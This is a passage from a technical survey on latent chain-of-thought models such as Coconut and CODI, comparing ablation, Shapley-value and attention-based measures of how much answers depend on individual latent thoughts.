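
Swapping the first position changed nearly every answer, although the second, third and fourth positions can each supply the intermediate result almost as well or better. This is probably because these positions get the result from the first one, so they take on the swapped value too. After a swap at the third position, the first two still hold the original result, which the answer position can use. This would explain why the swap changed only about half of the answers, even though the third position alone was enough to answer 94% of problems correctly.

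### Comparing the profiles

The table sets the experiments side by side.

| Study | Model and task | Intervention | Later thoughts | Largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Coconut and CODI, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA | Zeros at one position | Recomputed | Middle positions |
| Cywinski and colleagues | CODI on Llama, three-step arithmetic | Averages or random vectors at one position | Not stated | Third and fifth |
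| Chang and colleagues | Six-thought models, GSM8K | Truncation, and edits to the second thought | None left after truncation, not stated for edits | Early, by their interpretation |
| Liang and Pan | Three-layer CODI, modular arithmetic | Vectors from another problem at one position | Free to change | First and second |
| *Read, Replace, Never Rewrite* | Two-layer Coconut-style model, graph search | Removal of one branch from a thought | Not stated | Last |

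Chang and colleagues' results should not count as a competing profile, because truncation does not isolate one position and they edited only one early thought. The other differences could come from the replacement value, the treatment of later thoughts, the task or the base model.

#### Replacement value

The replacement value is unlikely to explain why Li and colleagues found a peak in the middle, because their six replacements gave similar profiles on a CODI model built on Llama, the base model Cywinski and colleagues also used. For Coconut, using zeros as the replacement could still have affected the shape of the profile.

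The same-value averages in the arithmetic experiments keep the intermediate result and remove most other details of the problem, so they can leave accuracy unchanged even at a position the model depends on. An ordinary step-specific mean would also blur the intermediate result. Someone who looked only at the same-value condition would conclude that no position mattered.

#### Recomputation

The third position could seem more or less important depending on whether the model recomputes the later thoughts. In the team problem, suppose the researcher replaces the first intermediate result, 8, with 10. If the model recomputes the fifth thought, the second result becomes 10 × 2 = 20 and the answer should be 30. If the fifth thought keeps its original value, the second result stays at 16 and the answer should be 26. Both answers are wrong, so accuracy cannot distinguish the two cases. Counting how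 often the model gives each answer would show whether the third thought affects the answer mainly through the fifth or more directly.

Recomputation makes little difference for the fifth position because only one fed-back thought follows it. This makes the test in which the answer moved to a predicted value easier to interpret than the drop in accuracy at the third position.

#### Task

The difference between a broad peak and two separate positions most plausibly comes from the task. Each template problem has exactly two intermediate results, which the model always stores at the same two positions. GSM8K problems vary in length, so averaging over them mixes different patterns. Suppose that out of 100 problems, 40 have one intermediate result, stored at position 3, 40 have two, stored at positions 3 and 5, and 20 have none. If overwriting a stored result flips a quarter of the answers that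 depend on it, the flip rate is 20% at position 3, 10% at position 5 and zero elsewhere. If the model stores the results of some problems one position earlier or later, these peaks spread into a single hump in the middle.

Splitting the GSM8K flip rates by the number of steps in the written solution could test this explanation. If it is right, problems with the same number of steps should have sharper peaks than the full test set.

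Even within one family of tasks, the pattern changes with problem length. When Liang and Pan trained their model on problems with one more step, the first and second intermediate results appeared in order, and the second was concentrated near the end of the latent sequence. On problems with four or more steps, the latent positions usually showed only the last one or two intermediate results, so a model with six latent positions does not necessarily give each step of a long problem its own position.

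Aswal and colleagues found that removing latent thoughts hurt performance on arithmetic but not on their graph search problems, so a flat profile on a graph task would not be surprising. But the two-layer search model did need its latent thoughts, so the type of task alone does not predict the result.

#### Base model

Differences between base models mostly seem to affect the size of the flip rates. Li and colleagues found smaller effects in stronger models, the largest with four billion parameters. Chang and colleagues used one base model with three billion parameters and two with eight billion. In their truncation experiment, discarding all six thoughts changed about as many answers as zeroing a single thought did in some of Li and colleagues' models. Larger models may work out more of the answer from the question alone, but part of the gap probably comes from comparing truncation with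 zeroing.

The base model cannot explain why one result shows a middle peak and the other points to the third and fifth positions, because both come from CODI models built on the one-billion-parameter Llama. The training data may contribute, since Li and colleagues used the officially released CODI model for GSM8K, while Cywinski and colleagues trained theirs on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA together. Running the template problems on the released model would show whether it also stores intermediate results at the third and fifth positions.

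## Redundancy and the effect of removing all positions

Ablating one latent position may change nothing, either because the model doesn't use that position or because the other positions already supply enough information for the answer. Ablation can distinguish these cases only when several positions are removed together.

### The three-position example with a ceiling

So far, the score in the three-position example has been the sum of the contributions, which are 0.6, 1.5 and 0.8. Suppose now that the score is capped at 2, much as extra evidence barely changes the output of a model that is already almost certain. The contributions still add up to 2.9, which is 0.9 above the cap.

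| Positions zeroed | Sum of the remaining contributions | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 2 | – |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Zeroing position 1 or position 3 alone doesn't change the output, because the other two positions are still enough to reach the ceiling, but zeroing both lowers it by 0.5. The reductions from zeroing each of the three positions alone add up to only 0.6, while zeroing all three together lowers the output by 2. Positions 1 and 3 are redundant because the three positions together contribute more than is required to reach the ceiling, which can happen even if positions 1 and 3 hold different information.

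The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, spreads the whole score over the positions. Start with every position zeroed, restore them one at a time, and note how much each one raises the score. Then average over every possible order:

| Order of restoring | Gain from position 1 | Gain from position 2 | Gain from position 3 |
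|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.383 | 1.133 | 0.483 |

With v(S) for the score when only the positions in S keep their original values, the value of position i among n positions is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

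The three averages add up to 2, the full score, and positions 1 and 3 now get credit that single ablations did not give them.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Six latent positions have 64 subsets, so an exact calculation takes 64 runs per problem, compared with seven for a normal run and six single ablations. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes less computation but is less precise. Many subsets also overwrite four or five positions at once, which may put the model far from any normal state. The researcher must still make the same choices about replacement values and recomputation as in a single ablation.

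A Shapley value also doesn't show which positions can substitute for each other. The 0.383 for position 1 averages cases where it adds 0.6 and cases where it adds nothing. Ablating all 15 pairs of positions would show these backups directly, but it would take 15 more runs per problem. Most studies of latent reasoning remove all the thoughts together, which takes the least compute.

### Needed, or influential when present

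A position is needed if the model does worse without it. It has influence if changing its content, without removing it, changes the output. Position 1 in the example is not needed, since the model does no worse when it is zeroed. But it has influence, because changing its value from 1 to −1 would bring the sum down to 1.7, below the ceiling.

The pause-as-thought model that Aswal and colleagues trained on ProsQA shows the same difference. On GPT-2, its accuracy was 95.6% with the latent positions deleted and 95.4% with them intact. Accuracy fell, however, when they kept the positions but removed the part of the hidden vectors that was specific to each problem.

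The reverse also happens: RoT needed something in its latent positions, but a constant served as well as its own latents.

### Removing every latent thought

Aswal and colleagues removed all latent thoughts from Coconut, CODI and pause-as-thought models, so that each went straight from the question to its output. They also tested a Coconut variant trained with a shuffled curriculum, in which the training stage was chosen at random 30% of the time instead of following the schedule. The table gives accuracy with and without the thoughts.

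| Model | GPT-2, ProsQA | GPT-2, GSM8K | Llama, ProsQA | Llama, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 → 97.8% | 35.7 → 7.7% | 99.6 → 99.6% | 33.2 → 12.1% |
| Coconut, shuffled curriculum | 96.0 → 91.8% | 30.8 → 39.1% | 99.8 → 99.8% | 51.7 → 49.4% |
| CODI | 79.6 → 79.8% | 41.8 → 24.8% | 99.8 → 99.8% | 44.6 → 23.5% |
| Pause-as-thought | 95.4 → 95.6% | 26.4 → 21.4% | 99.8 → 99.8% | 26.8 → 3.9% |

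On ProsQA, removing all latent positions meaningfully reduced accuracy only for the shuffled GPT-2 model. In the four Llama models, none of the 500 answers changed between right and wrong. On GSM8K, Coconut and CODI lost between 17 and 28 percentage points of accuracy. But pause-as-thought on Llama lost 23 points, more than Coconut or CODI on the same base model, even though it has no feedback between its latent positions. A large loss on removal is therefore not evidence that the recurrence does the reasoning.

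The shuffled GPT-2 model improved on GSM8K when its thoughts were removed, with 184 wrong answers becoming right and 74 right answers becoming wrong. The curriculum may explain this. Coconut's training starts with full written solutions, and a shuffled curriculum keeps returning to them, so the model may write out the steps when it has no thoughts. Its accuracy without thoughts is 39.1%, close to the 41.9% that GPT-2 reaches when trained on written reasoning. The Llama version's is 49.4%, close to the 53.3% that Llama reaches with that training. If this explanation is right, removing the thoughts made the model switch from latent to written reasoning, and reading its outputs would confirm it.

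#### How much of the loss comes from lack of practice

An ordinary Coconut model always uses latent thoughts by the end of its training, so removing them also forces it to answer in a way it is no longer trained to. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models to answer GSM8K questions directly, with no reasoning. Their GPT-2 model scored 16.8%, about nine points more than Coconut scored without its thoughts. On Llama, the direct model scored 30.1%, not far below the 33.2% that Coconut scored with its thoughts. These figures come from separate studies and training runs, but they suggest that the lack of recent training without thoughts accounts for a good part of the drop in accuracy, especially on Llama.

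Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained single models to answer directly, after written reasoning, or after latent thoughts, depending on a control token. These models had practice answering without latent thoughts, and most of the benefit of using latent thoughts disappeared.

| Accuracy on GSM8K | Answering directly | Using latent thoughts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | −0.3 |
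| Coconut, Llama | 29.2% | 30.1% | +0.9 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | +5.9 |
| CODI, Llama | 36.1% | 33.7% | −2.4 |

On ProsQA the two modes never differed by more than 0.4 points. The comparison may understate what latent thoughts can do, because joint training seems to have weakened the latent mode. Coconut on GPT-2 scored 22.1% here, compared with 33.1% when trained for latent reasoning alone. Still, a model can depend heavily on its latent positions when they do little to improve its performance on the task.

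#### How many thoughts the answers need

Removing all positions also does not show how many thoughts would have been enough. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's early-stopping test estimates this by finding the point after which a model's answer no longer changes. On ProsQA, the Coconut models gave their final answer with no latent thoughts in nearly every case. CODI reached its final answer after 4% of its thoughts on GPT-2 and under 1% on Llama. Models that reasoned in writing needed between 75% and 98% of their steps on the same task.

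On GSM8K, Coconut on GPT-2 needed 69% of its thoughts on average, or about four of the six, and CODI needed 54%. On Llama, Coconut needed 23%, or little more than one thought, and CODI needed 38%. The standard deviations were more than 30 percentage points, so some problems needed none of the thoughts and others needed nearly all of them.

The Llama figure for Coconut seems to conflict with the removal result, in which Aswal and colleagues' model lost almost two thirds of its accuracy. The two results can both hold if most answers need little more than one or two thoughts. Ablating the fourth or fifth position would then have a small effect, even though removing all six greatly reduces accuracy.

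### Recovery scores for one thought and for all of them

Aswal and colleagues study redundancy by restoring vectors instead of removing them. In a run on a different problem, they restored the original vectors for one latent position, all latent positions, or the whole question. The recovery scores below are calculated from the average divergences they report for GSM8K, where 1 means full recovery.

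| Model | One latent position | All latent positions | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 0.07 to 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Coconut with shuffled curriculum, GPT-2 | 0.03 to 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 0.06 to 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Pause-as-thought, GPT-2 | 0.12 to 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Coconut, Llama | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Coconut with shuffled curriculum, Llama | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
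| CODI, Llama | 0.05 to 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Pause-as-thought, Llama | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

For Coconut on GPT-2, the latent thoughts together recover more of the original output than the question does. They can shift the answer back towards the original problem even when the model is given a different one. No single thought has nearly as large an effect. The second position scores highest and the sixth lowest.

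The six single scores for that model add up to 1.82, far more than the 0.69 for all six together. The same happens in the example with a ceiling, where restoring each position alone in a fully zeroed run raises the score by 0.6, 1.5 and 0.8, a total of 2.9, but restoring all three together raises it by only 2. When positions overlap, adding up single ablations underestimates their joint effect, while adding up single restorations overestimates it.

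Redundancy is not the only possible reason that the single scores add up to more than the joint score, because restoring an early thought might also improve the thoughts computed from it. This feedback cannot be the whole explanation, since pause-as-thought has none and its single scores still add up to 0.84, about twice its joint score of 0.43. However, its positions can attend to one another, so some of the same information may be counted more than once.

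The shuffled GPT-2 model is the clearest example of latent thoughts that influence a model's answers without being needed for accuracy. Restoring the thoughts recovers 0.64 of the original output, yet accuracy rises when they are removed. An auditor who saw only the removal result might ignore the thoughts, even though they strongly affect the answer in normal use.

On Llama, the scores are lower for every method except pause-as-thought. In Coconut, restoring all the latent positions recovers 0.20, while restoring only the token that ends latent mode recovers 0.73. On GPT-2, that token recovers only 0.12. The Llama model has evidently collected most of the information that determines its answer at that last token, and the low score for the latent positions suggests that much of this information came from the question. Aswal and colleagues describe recovery from the latent positions on Llama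 as high for CODI and negligible for pause-as-thought, but their averages are 0.29 for CODI and 0.47 for pause-as-thought.

On ProsQA with GPT-2, restoring the latent positions recovered almost nothing (at most 0.07 in Coconut), while restoring the question recovered 0.90. On Llama, restoring Coconut's sixth thought recovered about 0.19, although the score was negative at some layers. Removing all the thoughts from this same model did not change whether any answer was correct. Large changes along certain gradient directions can also flip ProsQA answers, so the thoughts can have some effect on the output.

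### Bypassed thoughts or a backup route

The ProsQA results have two main interpretations. The model may find its answer in the question and never rely on the thoughts, or it may normally rely on them but find the answer another way when they are removed.

When part of a model is removed, other parts sometimes compensate, which is called self-repair. Researchers had seen this in ordinary language models before anyone looked for it in latent thoughts. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences that mention two people. They found attention heads that copy the correct name. When they disabled these heads, other heads that had contributed little began copying the name instead. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that ablating one attention layer could cause a later layer to compensate, which they called the hydra effect. Aswal and colleagues cite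 this work to argue that unchanged accuracy after the thoughts are removed does not show that the model wasn't using them before.

In self-repair, another part of the model changes what it contributes because something is missing. This differs from the ceiling in the three-position example, where positions 2 and 3 contribute the same amount whether or not position 1 is present. To tell self-repair from a bypass, a researcher could measure how much the direct route from the question contributes before and after removing the thoughts. Its contribution would be strong both times under a bypass, but would grow after the removal under self-repair.

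Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, argue for a bypass. They fine-tuned Coconut on ProsQA with GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, then compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers with and without latent thoughts. Accuracy fell by at most 1.0 percentage point. They describe this as predictions changing by at most 1%, but more answers could have flipped, because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy. In the smallest SmolLM2 model, where accuracy fell from 93.3% to 92.3%, up to 14.4% of the answers could have changed.

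Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' stronger evidence comes from decoding the hidden states at each reasoning step. In a model that reasons in writing, the next category on the path scored highest at the early steps, and the final answer scored highest only at the end. In Coconut, the final answer scored highest from the first step. They conclude that the model works out the answer in a single pass over the question and then copies it through the latent positions. Decoding alone cannot establish that later layers ignore those copies in normal use, but it shows that the answer was available before any latent reasoning.

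They found the opposite in small models trained from scratch on a simplified version of the task. Without latent thoughts, a two-layer model fell from 94.5% to 13.8% and a twelve-layer model fell from 91.2% to 34.1%. Intermediate steps favoured the next category on the path while still giving some probability to its neighbours. The effect of removing the thoughts also depended on depth and width. At about 15 million parameters each, a wide two-layer model averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without, while a narrow twelve-layer model averaged 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without.

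These drops may overstate what the thoughts contain. The models learned in training to name the first node on the path after one latent thought, the second after two, and so on. The number of thoughts therefore determines which node the model should name, and deleting them may change that node. Still, the contrast with the fine-tuned models suggests that pretraining makes a shortcut easier to find.

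### How reliance changes during training

The removal results so far come from fully trained models. Jin and colleagues tracked how the effect of overwriting every thought with noise changed during GPT-2's training with Coconut.

| Task | Answers changed at the first checkpoint tested | Answers changed at the last |
|---|---|---|
| ProsQA | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| GSM8K with two options | 31.6% | 10.1% |
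| GSM8K with a written number | 64.1% | 87.4% |

The number of thoughts grew during training, from one to six on ProsQA and from two to six on GSM8K, so the noise covered more positions at the end. This may have contributed to the rise in the last row, but it makes the two falls more striking. With noise in only the first position on ProsQA, the share of changed answers still fell, from 4.0% at epoch 15 to zero at epoch 48. Coconut was four points more accurate than a model that reasoned in writing on the two-option version of GSM8K, and nine points less accurate on the other version. Higher accuracy than written reasoning is therefore not evidence that a model depends on its thoughts.

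Jin and colleagues also tested whether the ProsQA model followed the path in the graph. They rewrote one sentence in each of 405 questions so that the other candidate became correct. Between epochs 11 and 20, accuracy on the original questions rose from 72.8% to 90.6%. Of the questions the model answered correctly, the share on which it switched to the new answer fell from 69.5% to 28.3% over the same period, and was about 17% at epoch 48. A GPT-2 model trained on written reasoning switched 73% of the time.

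The edits did not confuse the model in general, since at epoch 48 it still answered 96.8% of questions correctly when the edit left the answer the same. When the edit changed the answer, it got 20.9% of the same questions right. This is hard to explain by a backup route that searches equally well, because a search would follow the new path. A shortcut based on other features of the question explains it better, though the edited graphs may also have differed from those in training.

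For some problems, a route other than the latent thoughts does seem to track the graph. Jin and colleagues selected 41 questions on which the model followed the edit at both epoch 15 and epoch 48. At epoch 15, noise in the latent thoughts lowered the log-probability margin between the two answers by a median of 1.93 on the edited questions. At epoch 48 it lowered the margin by only 0.13, so the model still followed the edit but depended very little on its latent thoughts to do so. In another group of 68, noise still lowered the margin by 0.20 on the original questions at epoch 48, although by then it no longer flipped any answers in the main test.

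Responsiveness fell most at epoch 16, when the curriculum replaced the third written step and the shortest ProsQA problems became fully latent. To check whether the replacement caused the drop, Jin and colleagues extended the previous stage by six epochs. Responsiveness stayed level during that time and fell as soon as the next stage began. In another run, they trained each latent thought to predict the start of the category that its missing step would have reached. By the end, the model followed 30% of the edits, compared with 10% under the same schedule without the extra target.

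## Attention weight as a measure of importance

A single normal run gives the attention weights for every latent position, while ablation needs a separate run for each position or set of positions. But a position's effect on the answer depends on its weight and also on what its value vector contains, what the other positions contribute, and what later layers do with the result.

### From single weights to a score for each position

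The attention weight $\alpha_{l,h}(t,j)$ is the weight that head h in layer l gives to position j when it updates position t. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so one reading token has 144 weights for each latent position. A researcher can inspect the heads individually, as Liang and Pan do in a model with only six heads, or combine their weights.

Attention mass combines them by averaging. Aswal and colleagues take the token from which the model begins its answer as the reading position t. For a set of positions S, such as all the latent positions, they compute

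$$\text{mass}(S) = \sum_{j \in S} \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{l,h}(t, j)$$

where L is the number of layers and H the number of heads in each. The question, the latent thoughts and the reading token itself divide a total of 1 between them.

A long question reduces the mass on the latent positions even if the model has no preference for either. Attention lift corrects for this. Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *MUX*, define it as the mass on the K latent positions divided by the share they would get if the model spread its attention evenly over all N preceding tokens:

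$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{mass on the latent positions}}{K/N}$$

With six latent positions among 75 tokens, the even share is 8%. A mass of 4% therefore gives a lift of 0.5.

Another correction multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector it applies to. Goro Kobayashi and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2020, after finding that the language model BERT often gives large weights to separator tokens and punctuation whose value vectors are short.

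In the three-position example, these measures give different rankings. The values are single numbers, so the length of a value is just its size.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Lift over an even third | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Weight × size of value | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Change after zeroing the value | −0.6 | −1.5 | −0.8 | 2, 3, 1 |
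| Weight × distance of value from its average | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Change after mean ablation of the value | 0 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 3, 2, 1 |

Multiplying each position's attention weight by its value gives the same ranking as zero ablation, because zeroing removes exactly that product. Mean ablation reverses the ranking given by attention weight.

### When the ablation changes the weights

The match with zero ablation holds only if the attention weights stay fixed. But overwriting a latent thought also changes its key, so the head redistributes its attention.

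The size of this change depends on the raw scores, which cannot be recovered from the weights. The head computes each weight by raising e to the power of the raw score and dividing by the sum of the results for all the scores. For raw scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the powers are 6, 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Subtracting 2.30 from every score gives −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, which produce the same weights.

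Now suppose that zeroing a thought sets both its value and its raw score to 0, as it does in the first layer of a model without biases. The output, originally 2.9, changes as follows.

| Original raw scores | Zeroing thought 1 | Zeroing thought 2 | Zeroing thought 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.79, 1.10, 0 | +1.70 | −1.15 | −0.80 |
| −0.51, −1.20, −2.30 | −1.26 | −2.08 | −1.79 |

The ranking is 1, 2, 3 with the higher scores, the same as for attention, and 2, 3, 1 with the lower scores, the same as for weight times value. With the lower scores, zeroing the third thought raises its weight from 0.10 to 0.53, so the zeroed position gets more than half of the attention. The original weights alone do not distinguish the two cases.

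### Why attention and effect separate

A value vector can be long and still have little effect, because later layers may respond to only some of its dimensions. Values can also cancel. If two positions each have a weight of 0.4 and their values are 5 and −5, they contribute 2 and −2 to the output, which sum to zero. Zeroing either value changes the output by 2, but zeroing both leaves it unchanged.

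Some positions receive a lot of attention without helping to determine the answer. An attention head's weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the context is useful to it, and many models put the excess weight on a token that contributes little. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks and found that the first token of a text is often one. A latent position could also be an attention sink. Or it could receive attention for content that is nearly the same on every problem, which would affect the output without helping to distinguish one answer from another.

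Averaging attention weights across heads can understate the importance of a position that only one head uses. Suppose one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads gives a latent position a weight of 0.95 and copies a number from it, while the other 143 give it 0.01 each. The position's average weight is about 0.017. A second position that gets 0.03 from every head will rank higher, even if no head takes anything useful from it.

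High attention to a latent position in the upper layers also does not show that the model is using the latent thought itself, because at that depth the position holds information from the question and the earlier thoughts too.

Finally, the attention weights of the answer tokens don't measure influence that passes through later thoughts. The first thought can determine the answer in this way even when the answer tokens give it no attention.

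For these reasons, a low weight is somewhat more informative than a high one, which shows only that the position can affect the answer directly. Within one head, with the weights held fixed, replacing a value changes the output by the weight times the distance between the old value and the new one. Near-zero weights in every head and at every answer token are therefore good evidence that the position does not affect the answer directly, provided its values are not unusually large.

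### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about whether attention weights measure importance before latent reasoning models appeared. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks with a single attention layer on tasks such as text classification and question answering. The weights generally agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word at a time. Jain and Wallace could often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that a map of the weights does not reveal why a model gave its answer.

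In the three-position example, attention weights of 0.525, 0.475 and 0 give an output of 2.9, and so do weights of about 0.729, 0 and 0.271. Position 3 would seem irrelevant under the first set of weights, and position 2 under the second.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year, in *Attention is not not Explanation*, that Jain and Wallace had chosen the alternative weights separately for each text without showing that a trained model would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention, the weights could not move as far from the originals as Jain and Wallace's had. On some of the datasets, a model with fixed uniform weights did about as well as one with learned attention, so those tasks were a poor test of whether attention explains predictions. They also argued that attention can offer one plausible explanation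 without being the only correct one.

Jain and Wallace's objection matters more to an auditor of a latent reasoning model than Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply. The auditor wants to know which vectors the answer depends on, and a plausible account can't establish this if it may be one of several. The reply is useful for choosing controls, because attention means little unless the auditor knows how much a comparable model would show anyway.

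### Attention in models that never learned to use latent thoughts

Aswal and colleagues included such controls, measuring attention in the original GPT-2 and Llama models and in versions trained only on written reasoning, as well as in the latent reasoning models. They inserted latent positions into these control models, which had never learned to use them. The table groups their results by whether attention mass on the latent positions was high or low.

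| Model | GPT-2, ProsQA | GPT-2, GSM8K | Llama, ProsQA | Llama, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Low | High | Low | Slightly higher than on ProsQA |
| Coconut, shuffled curriculum | High | High | Low | Slightly higher than on ProsQA |
| CODI | Low | High | Low | Slightly higher than on ProsQA |
| Pause-as-thought | High | High | High | High |
| Original model | High | High | High | High |
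| Written reasoning only | High | High | High | High |

The original GPT-2 answered 2.4% of the ProsQA questions and 1.4% of the GSM8K problems correctly, yet it attended to the inserted positions on both tasks. High attention mass can therefore occur without latent training or successful reasoning. One likely reason is that the latent positions come just before the reading token, and language models tend to attend to recent tokens.

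Attention weight also fails to predict how removing the latent thoughts affects accuracy. On ProsQA, pause-as-thought on GPT-2 attends to its latent positions but is just as accurate without them. On GSM8K, Coconut and CODI on Llama attend fairly little to their latent positions, but each loses about 21 points of accuracy without them.

The attention in pause-as-thought may still indicate another kind of influence, since its ProsQA accuracy on GPT-2 fell when only the problem-specific content was removed from the latent positions. On Llama, accuracy fell under nearly every replacement Aswal and colleagues tried, and held only when each position received the average of that problem's own latent vectors. Coconut and CODI, which made little use of their latent positions on ProsQA, lost little accuracy under the same changes.

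This fits how attention works, since bad content at a position the model attends to can do harm even if the model could have found the answer elsewhere. But attention doesn't fully predict the harm, because the shuffled Coconut model on GPT-2 also attended to its latent positions and withstood these changes.

### Visual latents that receive more attention when they are empty

Some vision-language models produce latent thoughts that are meant to represent an intermediate image, such as an enlarged part of a photograph. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models, LanteRn, LVR, Monet and ILVR. In training, each model learns to match "oracle" latents, which a vision encoder or a teacher model computes from the actual intermediate image. To answer a question, the model produces a short block of latents, then text, then its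 answer.

The attention measurements cover three of the models and use the text tokens that follow the latent block. The table compares each model's own latents with oracle latents and with zeros. The accuracies are for VisCoT, a set of questions about images that was also the main source of training data for these three models.

| Model | Attention: own | Attention: oracle | Attention: zeros | Accuracy: own | Accuracy: oracle | Accuracy: zeros |
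|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LanteRn, before reinforcement learning | 0.46% | 0.67% | 2.23% | 78% | 79% | 79% |
| LVR | 4.02% | 3.97% | 5.20% | 73% | 77% | 76% |
| Monet, after reinforcement learning | 1.92% | 1.79% | 7.08% | 83% | 86% | 85% |

In all three models, zeros received the most attention, although they contain nothing about the image. Oracle latents, which contain relevant information, received more attention than the model's own latents only in LanteRn. Zeros also received the most attention from the answer tokens in every model. In LanteRn, they received 1.43%, compared with 0.24% for the model's own latents.

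Viveiros and colleagues do not explain the increase, but the keys may account for it. If a model without biases has learned to give its own latents strongly negative raw scores, zeros will receive more attention at the first layer, as the third thought did in the example with lower raw scores.

LanteRn's results by depth fit this idea. A zero input should differ most from a normal latent in the lower layers, before the model has written new content into the position. Attention to the latent positions rose from 0.05% to 4.34% in the lowest quarter of layers, but only from 0.49% to 1.16% in the highest quarter. In a single head, a rise from 0.05% to 4.34% would require the raw scores at those positions to increase by about 4.5.

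The explanation needs some adjustment for LanteRn, because its base model, Qwen2.5-VL, adds learned biases to its keys. A zero input therefore produces a fixed key instead of a zero key, but that key could still score higher than the model's own latents. The depth pattern fits Monet less well, since attention to zeros rose at least threefold in every quarter of its layers, and most in the highest quarter. Comparing the raw scores, before the model turns them into weights, would test the explanation.

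#### What the replacements did to accuracy

Besides replacing the latents with zeros, Viveiros and colleagues tried random noise, latents computed from part of an unrelated image, and skipping the latent block. They tested all four models, including versions of LanteRn and Monet before and after reinforcement learning. On two visual perception benchmarks, every model stayed within two percentage points of its normal accuracy under at least one replacement. LVR attended to its latents more than the other two models did, yet its accuracy on VisCoT rose from 73% to 78% when it skipped them.

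Before reinforcement learning, Monet scored 76% with its own latents, 41% when they were replaced with zeros, 75% with latents from an unrelated image, and 78% with no latents. As in the chess experiments, most of the drop came from the zeros themselves, not from losing information.

Across 18 combinations of model and benchmark, Viveiros and colleagues also found no case where a model was significantly more accurate with its own latents than under every replacement. This is a demanding test, and two of the benchmarks had fewer than 300 questions, which makes real differences harder to detect, but VisCoT had 3,000. The result supports the conclusion that these models do not need their latents for accuracy, but it doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

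They then changed the training so that the latents would be useful. In one experiment, they hid the relevant part of each image and supplied it only through oracle latents. LanteRn scored 75% with those latents and 59% with zeros in their place. In another, the model had to work out how a shape like a Tetris piece would look after a rotation, and the oracle latents showed the rotated shape. It scored 86% with oracle latents and 25% with zeros, the same as guessing. With its own latents, it scored only 33%.

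These two retrained models would be a good test of whether attention measures importance. They clearly use the content of their oracle latents, while the original LanteRn does not. If attention to the latents tracks their use, it should be much higher in the retrained models and should fall when zeros replace the oracle latents. Viveiros and colleagues report attention only for the released models, which make little use of their latents.

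### Higher lift in MUX

Suleymanzade and colleagues use attention to argue that their method, MUX, makes better use of latent thoughts. MUX trains each thought to encode one step of a written solution. It gives each token position in the step a different weight and sums the tokens into a single distribution over the vocabulary. The model learns to produce a latent thought whose decoded distribution matches this target. The training loss also penalizes errors in the answer and includes a term like CODI's, which matches hidden states just before the answer.

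A comparison of MUX with CODI on GSM8K used a one-billion-parameter Llama model with six latent thoughts. Attention was measured in the last layer at the marker that closes latent mode and at the four tokens of "The answer is:".

| Attention lift | MUX | CODI |
|---|---|---|
| All five tokens | 0.633 | 0.542 |
| The colon only | 0.544 | 0.295 |

On 91.8% of the problems, attention from the colon to the latent thoughts was higher in MUX than in CODI. Suleymanzade and colleagues conclude that MUX uses its latent reasoning more effectively.

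All four lifts are below 1, so the latent thoughts in both models get less than an even share of attention. The thoughts may still be important, because an even share is a misleading standard when there is an attention sink. If the first of 75 tokens gets 60% of the attention, the other 74 have an average lift of only about 0.4, and a lift of 0.544 is above average. Some of the gap between MUX and CODI could also come from a difference in how much attention goes to the sink. Leaving the first token out of the calculation would show how much.

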